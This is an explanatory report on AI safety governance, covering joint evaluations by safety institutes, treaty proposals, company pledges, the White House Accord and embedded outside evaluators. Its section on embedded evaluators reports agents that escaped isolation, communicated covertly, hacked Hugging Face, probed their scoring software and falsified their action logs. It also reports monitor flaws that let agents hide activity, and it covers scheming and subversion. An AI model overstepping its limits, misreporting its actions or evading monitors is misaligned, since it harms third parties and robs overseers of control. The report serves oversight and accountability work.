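In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large's cyber skills. It ran 40 hacking tasks ten times each in two languages, for a total of 800 attempts, and gave the model 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, also ten times each. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members had learned from the earlier pilot to agree on the instructions before testing and use the same software, Inspect, so they spent less time reconciling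 results afterwards.

### Agents

In July 2025 the network published a joint testing exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

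American participation is unclear. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants and leaves out the United States, while the Japan AI Safety Institute counts ten countries.

Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because evaluators have to judge what an agent does as well as what it writes. The exercise found that agents can mishandle sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent may not recognise that a file is confidential or that its audience should not see it. Human and automated graders sometimes disagreed about whether an action was acceptable in its context. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with a joint test on data leaks.

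### Why competent teams get different scores

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) collects what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had learned. Some differences in scores arise before anyone grades an answer. Clearer instructions or more computation for reasoning can raise a model's score, and active safeguards can lower it. Two companies may also serve the same model differently; one might store its weights less precisely to save money. For agents, the choice of tools also matters, since an agent that can run code may finish a task it could not finish by writing text.

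The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task on each attempt, and a team gives it ten independent attempts. If one success is enough, the chance that the model passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the team reports the average success rate, the expected score is 10%. If the team requires success in most attempts, the model will almost never pass. Counting a single success as a pass makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, while the average is a better measure of how reliable a product is.

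In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to record all these choices and to score every model by the same rules. It sometimes allows different instructions for different models, because instructions that suit one model may make it harder to see what another can do. But a team that keeps adjusting its instructions may end up fitting them to particular questions. The network therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

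These details would have legal consequences under a treaty. If a treaty had set a limit of 80 for the F1 score on SQuAD2.0, Llama would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones. A government that wanted its companies to pass could get a low score by making little effort to bring out a model's abilities. Shared methods make this easier to detect, although they cannot determine how much risk governments should accept.

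The guidance does not yet cover the tests that a treaty would need most. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. AISI's simulated company networks and its August findings on unauthorised actions both fall outside it.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because other teams can repeat a test only if they know how it was done. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for material that could be misused or that developers could use to train a model on the answers.

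### A treaty built on the network

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would give a network of AI safety institutes authority over developers. Governments would first agree on a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model. Any developer that exceeded it would face audits of its models, information security and management. The network would oversee these audits and could pause development only if it judged the risks unacceptable.

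Computation is a convenient trigger because training a powerful model takes many specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. More computation also tends to make models more capable. But the relationship is not exact, and better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually start to miss dangerous models. Some researchers want governments to revise the threshold every couple of months, much faster than states usually amend treaties.

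Governments and researchers have not agreed on the threshold either. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models with systemic risk. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold range. A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models but also bring many harmless ones under inspection.

A pause would be harder to justify than an inspection. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science and cannot certify that a model is safe. Righetti, a researcher they discuss, adds that passing a test for a dangerous ability does not prove that a model is dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners could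 make a weapon with AI's help.

Other researchers, Miotti and Wasil, would make the developer prove that its model is safe. Current tests are so weak that they might rarely prove a model either safe or dangerous. Most cases could therefore go against whoever has the burden of proof, whether that is a developer who wants to continue or an auditor who wants to order a pause.

### What the network lacks

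The network has no legal power to carry out this plan. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, but the British and American institutes rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and no member can order a developer in another country to stop training. Governments would have to give the network's decisions legal force, probably through national laws that require a regulator to act on them.

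It would also need secure access to unreleased models. The pilot and the language exercise avoided this problem by using open-weight models. Members have yet to show that they can share an unreleased model without leaking its weights or weaknesses. One member's government was also blocking another member's institute, because the White House had asked in September 2026 that new models be kept from AISI.

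As a compromise, the institute in a developer's home country could run the tests while others check its code and records, as the three teams did in the pilot. This would protect the model's weights, but the other institutes would have to trust that the records were complete and that the tests had used the right model.

A larger gap is that China, which is home to frontier developers, is not a member of the network. Members can test Chinese open-weight models after release, but by then it is too late to pause their development. A treaty limited to the ten members would restrain American companies but not their Chinese competitors, which would give the US government a strong reason to refuse it.

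Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests linking the institutes' work with the UN's scientific panel on AI. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works on responsible AI. The link could help countries outside the network influence what evaluators measure and how. It would be easier to arrange than new memberships but would not give anyone access to a Chinese developer's unreleased models.

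## Company pledges, from Seoul in 2024 to the White House Accord in 2026

Governments that cannot make developers submit to testing have often asked them for public promises instead. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Neither document is legally binding, so the value of each depends on whether outsiders can tell when a company breaks its pledge and whether the company then faces any consequences.

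### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. The first signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The signatories agreed to manage the risks of their frontier models, to hold themselves accountable for doing so, and to be open about their methods with outsiders, including governments.

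Each company promised to define in advance the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It would assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds. It would also publish a safety framework explaining its approach before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

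The companies promised not to develop a dangerous model, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company with a high threshold can keep the promise while taking risks that another signatory would refuse.

An earlier pledge had already given some reason to doubt that companies would keep the Seoul commitments. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK AI Security Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments*.

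### What a safety framework does

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit. With the commitments made at the summit, governments came to expect frameworks from the whole industry, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one.

A typical framework links a dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs stronger protection if it could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests for that ability during and after training. If the model has it, or if tests cannot rule it out, the developer must add the safeguards before going further. These usually include filters that block dangerous requests and better security for the model's weights.

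Anthropic used its framework this way in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the framework's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter security and filters than earlier models had. However, Anthropic had written the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results itself.

### How companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether companies had kept an earlier set of eight pledges, made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. It broke each pledge into specific actions and checked these against what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

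A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and not described how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The researchers could only score what companies disclosed, so the study is better evidence about openness than about safety. But if a company discloses nothing, nobody outside can tell whether it has kept its promise.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that followed Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from practices that no developer had adopted. Most frameworks did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, even though the Seoul promise depends on such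 a limit.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with a panel of experts grading companies on their policies and conduct. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgement of what is adequate, and the institute is a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development. Still, all three studies found large differences between companies that had made similar promises, which suggests that the promises themselves did not determine what companies did.

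### Rewriting a promise

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version added regular risk reports and plans for improving safety, which may tell outsiders more than the old policy did.

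The new policy removes the obligation to pause in a close race, when such a promise matters most because pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage. A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it and the world may be no safer, but this was just as true in 2023.

Anthropic had also accepted the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds. The Seoul text did not change in February 2026, but it gave other signatories and governments no way to object when a company weakened its policy for carrying out the commitments.

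### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long. Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on signing day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

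The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls. Each company has to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also has to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The controls apply during training as well as after release.

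For the second layer, a company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The accord does not define "empower", and a team that can halt a training run has much more influence than one that can only write to the managers responsible for the run.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. Suppose a company decides to review 1% of its agents' activity for signs of hacking. The company would pass if an auditor confirmed that it does this, even if 1% is far too little to catch an attack. An evaluator who works inside the company might notice the weakness, but the accord lets each company decide whether to have one.

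The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and must make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Bad news can therefore reach the board without going through managers who want to release a product. But the committee's independence depends partly on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

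### What the accord leaves out

The layers resemble the way a public company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But a financial auditor works to common accounting standards, the company has to publish the auditor's opinion, and executives who deceive investors can go to prison. The accord leaves each company to choose its own tests, does not require companies to publish their audits, and sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor either.

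Without a common test method, two companies could both pass their audits after meeting very different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so these differences may narrow. The lack of publication would be harder to make up for. The accord is supposed to give the public confidence in the technology, yet a company could keep a damning audit private.

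Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord's text allows for firmer rules later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The task force Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

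The accord originally had no timetable. Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House announced dates in a statement, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

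The order of these steps is awkward, because companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. The wording about the board committees is also weaker than the rest, since a company that misses the January date can say it aimed to meet it. All the dates were still ahead when the White House announced them, but one signatory, Anthropic, had already made some progress by starting to work with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'.

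### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The accord may have more legal force than its text suggests. Federal law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, act against companies that deceive consumers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the companies made their promises publicly, the FTC could step in if they break them, without the need for a new regulator. Cato also likes that companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them.

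To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. Some broken promises would fit this standard well. If a developer told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, and no auditor had, the customers would have relied on a false statement when they bought the product. The dates announced in December help because it is easy to establish whether a company has hired an auditor.

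Other promises are too vague to enforce easily. If one of its agents broke into another company, a developer that had promised "robust" controls could argue that they were robust but not perfect. The FTC would have to show what "robust" meant to customers and that the controls fell short of it, and it would probably need the audit reports to do so. It can demand documents in an investigation, but it first needs a reason to suspect something, which it is less likely to have when audits are private.

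The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order restricting the company's conduct, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. This can take years. In 2012, the FTC finalised an order against Facebook over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating it. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

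A company can also avoid the charge of deception by changing its promise openly. The FTC has warned AI companies against hiding changes in "legalese, fine print, or buried hyperlinks", according to Business Today's *Anthropic to use Claude conversations for AI training unless users opt out* (2025). The warning was about terms and policies, but the same reasoning would apply to a safety pledge that a company quietly dropped. When a company announces a weaker policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, it is hard to argue that the company is deceiving anyone about what it will do next.

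Consumer law is also a poor fit for these risks. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI had misled its own customers would be a separate question. The FTC's independence is another concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's AI task force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. He may therefore know more about the companies' progress than an outside regulator would, but he would also have to decide whether to expose the failure of an arrangement that his own administration promotes.

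Private lawsuits might matter more. Cato suggests that audits would help courts distinguish accidents from recklessness. A developer that ignored its auditor's warning would struggle to defend itself if the warning came out in court. Knowing this, companies would have a reason to act on what auditors find, but they may also be tempted to ask for audits that find less.

### The announcements of 30 November 2026

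The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits on their own industry in essays published on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also described what Anthropic had done without waiting for a law.

Anthropic put off its next training run until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and make its behaviour more reliable. It had transferred dozens of technical employees to safety, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of models that did not meet the standards it considered necessary.

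The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. This responds to the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, each better at the work than the last, until people are no longer involved. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. This gives human researchers some time to study the new model before it influences the next one. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model internally for safety and security research once it has confirmed that this is safe.

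Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic was slowing down, though no promise required it to. This is some evidence that a company's intentions matter more than its written commitments. It is also a reason for caution, because Anthropic can end the delay and the waiting period as freely as it began them.

Amodei thinks voluntary steps spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts the benefits outweigh the harm. To lead the race, Anthropic has to build models near the frontier, which pushes competitors to build faster. If the best safety practice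 in the industry is still inadequate, persuading others to copy it doesn't solve the problem.

Competition also limits what one company can do alone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October. Anthropic's trial wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

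Amodei's proposed law has five parts. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Testing and company audits would be mandatory. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Finally, safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could block training or deployment if a developer did not meet them. American states could still set stricter rules in many areas, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

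In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Brockman, proposed industry standards, rather than mandatory rules, to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal depends on agreement between developers, gives governments no specific role, and leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that ignored a limit.

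OpenAI had supported legislation earlier in the year. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). So OpenAI favours some binding rules, but its newest and most ambitious proposal is for a pledge.

OpenAI wants to set the limits using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures over time. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which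 outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and it says it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. This uncertainty is a real weakness in voluntary restraint, because a company may be willing to slow down if others do the same, but a pledge that nobody can check gives it little reason to believe they will.

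### Who benefits from the rules

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in response to Amodei that regulating developers who can afford "armies of lawyers" lets established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length but said nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

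Smaller developers had already complained about the government's voluntary arrangements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies in August 2026 to discuss a framework for frontier models, and that it annoyed smaller AI labs by keeping the resulting rules private.

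Supporters of regulation can reply that most small companies would be exempt. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 places its obligations on developers of the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that builds a video product on someone else's model would not have to hire an auditor. The waiting period could even help challengers by slowing the companies whose models advance the most and giving others time to catch up.

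This answers the criticism for most start-ups, but not for a company trying to reach the frontier. Such a company would face audits, evaluators and security requirements just as it began to compete with the leaders, and the costs would take up a larger share of its budget than of theirs. Legislators could reduce this burden by having the government pay for testing or by publishing clear requirements well in advance. Removing it entirely would mean exempting some dangerous models, because a model's capacity for harm does not depend on the size of the company that built it.

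The charge applies at least as strongly to voluntary pledges as to laws. Under the White House Accord, six established companies meet to write the standards for their own industry, and smaller competitors have no right to take part. Congress would have to debate a law in public, where those competitors could object.

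## Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies

A company's pledge is easier to check from inside the company. An embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but has nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Government testers mostly study how a model behaves in their own tests, while an embedded evaluator can also study how the developer uses and supervises its models before release.

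### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of AI agents that were supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and attacked Hugging Face over several days, breaking into the systems that run its live service. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, hundreds of agents eventually joined in.

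OpenAI had monitoring software meant to catch this kind of behaviour by reading an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. The paper, from the research organisation GovAI, is the most detailed study of how embedded evaluators could work.

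OpenAI let two nonprofits examine what its agents had done. METR tests what AI systems can do without human help, and Redwood Research studies the risk of people losing control of them. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions about their draft report. They spent six days there in total.

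The two organisations worked from the same set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. They could also ask OpenAI how it had put the data together. They found that one of the agents' main motives was to learn how the software that scored their test worked. They also found that agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, the commands did not match what the agent had done.

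Neither organisation could question the model involved or directly inspect data from OpenAI's infrastructure. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because some runs had ended early or their environments had been reset. The material was also far too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", a line Mother Jones quoted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The inquiry is better evidence of what many of the agents under investigation did than of why they did it, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the model again under different conditions.

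From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the repairs.

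METR had tried the same thing at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring systems. An agent could change a single setting to make its activity look as if it came from a different product, and the monitors would then ignore it. Simple tricks also fooled the monitors reliably, even after a warning about the attack. METR described the flaw in the setting as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw is probably the best argument for embedding, because a tester with a customer's access would have had little chance of finding it.

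### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's internal risk assessment staff. The main aim was for outsiders to verify that a developer follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or a security risk, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

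Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The White House Accord, signed later that month, let each company choose whether to embed evaluators.

The pledges left a lot undecided. Employees of the same company can have very different access, and neither pledge settled who would pay the evaluators or what would happen if a company ignored them.

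### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and an evaluator should settle before the work begins.

The scope could include anything from the protection of model weights to a promise to slow development. Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least three areas related to a developer's internal use of AI. The first is whether monitoring software covers what agents do, recognises harmful behaviour, and alerts someone in time to stop it. The second is security controls and permissions, including whether agents can escape isolation or obtain passwords and computing power they don't need. The third is alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, during training and in use.

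Evaluators can gather information from a developer's systems, its staff and its documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend using all three, because each can be checked against the others. A policy document may describe a safeguard that engineers know is unreliable, and a live test can show whether it works. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do comparable work. If they ask for more, the developer should agree unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing.

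An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered a set of agreed questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is easiest to plan, but it may end just as the evaluators begin to understand the systems. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon go out of date. Some US regulators already maintain a continuous presence in other industries. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps examiners on site at the largest banks.

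The timing of assessments matters most when evaluators are not there all the time. Assessments can happen when the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or without warning. A developer that chooses the date may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would let evaluators see normal practice, but they are hard to arrange when visitors need vetting, supervision and special equipment. Charnock and colleagues recommend regular reviews until continuous assessment is feasible, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes.

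Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on the terms of engagement, which cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, independence and legal protection. Evaluators should keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. A developer could also promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

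After an assessment, the public may learn nothing, learn only that it took place, or receive a summary or a detailed report of the findings. People who learn only that an assessment took place might mistake this for approval. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, including the evidence, its limits and any advice the developer has not yet followed. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

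The last choice is where to escalate a serious concern that the developer does not deal with. There may be no formal route, or the concern may go to a senior employee, an independent body such as the board, or a government. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee accountable for the response, send serious or unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and add a route to government as the practice matures. Escalation is the weakest part of their design, because until the government route exists, a company whose board ignores a warning risks little except bad publicity.

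### Where the designs conflict

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the developer. The developer should admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. They should have the same level of access as highly privileged employees. Both the letter and the GovAI paper say evaluators should not have significant commercial ties to the developers they assess.

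Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, builds its assessment around specific claims. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its work at OpenAI concerns subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

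- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An evaluator can try to disprove a claim if it is specific. For example, one well-documented attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim, although no search could prove it true. Apollo also wants to examine training, because it believes tests of a finished model are not enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and later stop showing them without having changed its aims.

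An evaluator who tests only agreed claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to mention. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for such "unknown unknowns" too. Evaluators can do both if they have time to follow up surprises. But Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

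OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a secure workspace, procedures for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each assessment begins with an agreed scope, and OpenAI provides the access it considers necessary for that scope. The Forum and the GovAI paper would instead give evaluators an employee's access by default and have the developer justify exceptions. Under OpenAI's approach, an evaluator who finds something unexpected has to make the case for any further access needed to investigate it.

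The Forum also wants candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule helps keep rumours out of a report, but it also makes it harder for employees to warn the public through an evaluator.

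The rules on publication also differ. The Forum would allow only time-limited redactions that protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The nonprofit Transluce, which is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, has agreed to tighter limits. Under the terms described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about those models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal testing. Transluce will, however, give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is closer to what the Forum asked for.

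These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the main reason Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

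### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose an evaluator wants to check a developer's claim that its software monitors every run of its internal agents. The developer provides a complete log of the runs. The evaluator picks 300 runs at random and finds that the software monitored all of them.

Some unmonitored runs may still exist outside the sample. If a share *p* of all runs went unmonitored, the chance that a random run was monitored is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 were is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

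(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for a small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So 300*p* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/300, or 1%.

The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but the developer claimed that it was zero. In a company with a million agent runs, 1% would be 10,000 unmonitored runs. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need to check about 3,000 runs and find no failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 300 runs would contain no failures about 74% of the time.

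Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of work, as they were in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. If those tests make up a tiny part of the log, a random sample may contain none of them. An evaluator should therefore sample the riskiest kinds of work separately.

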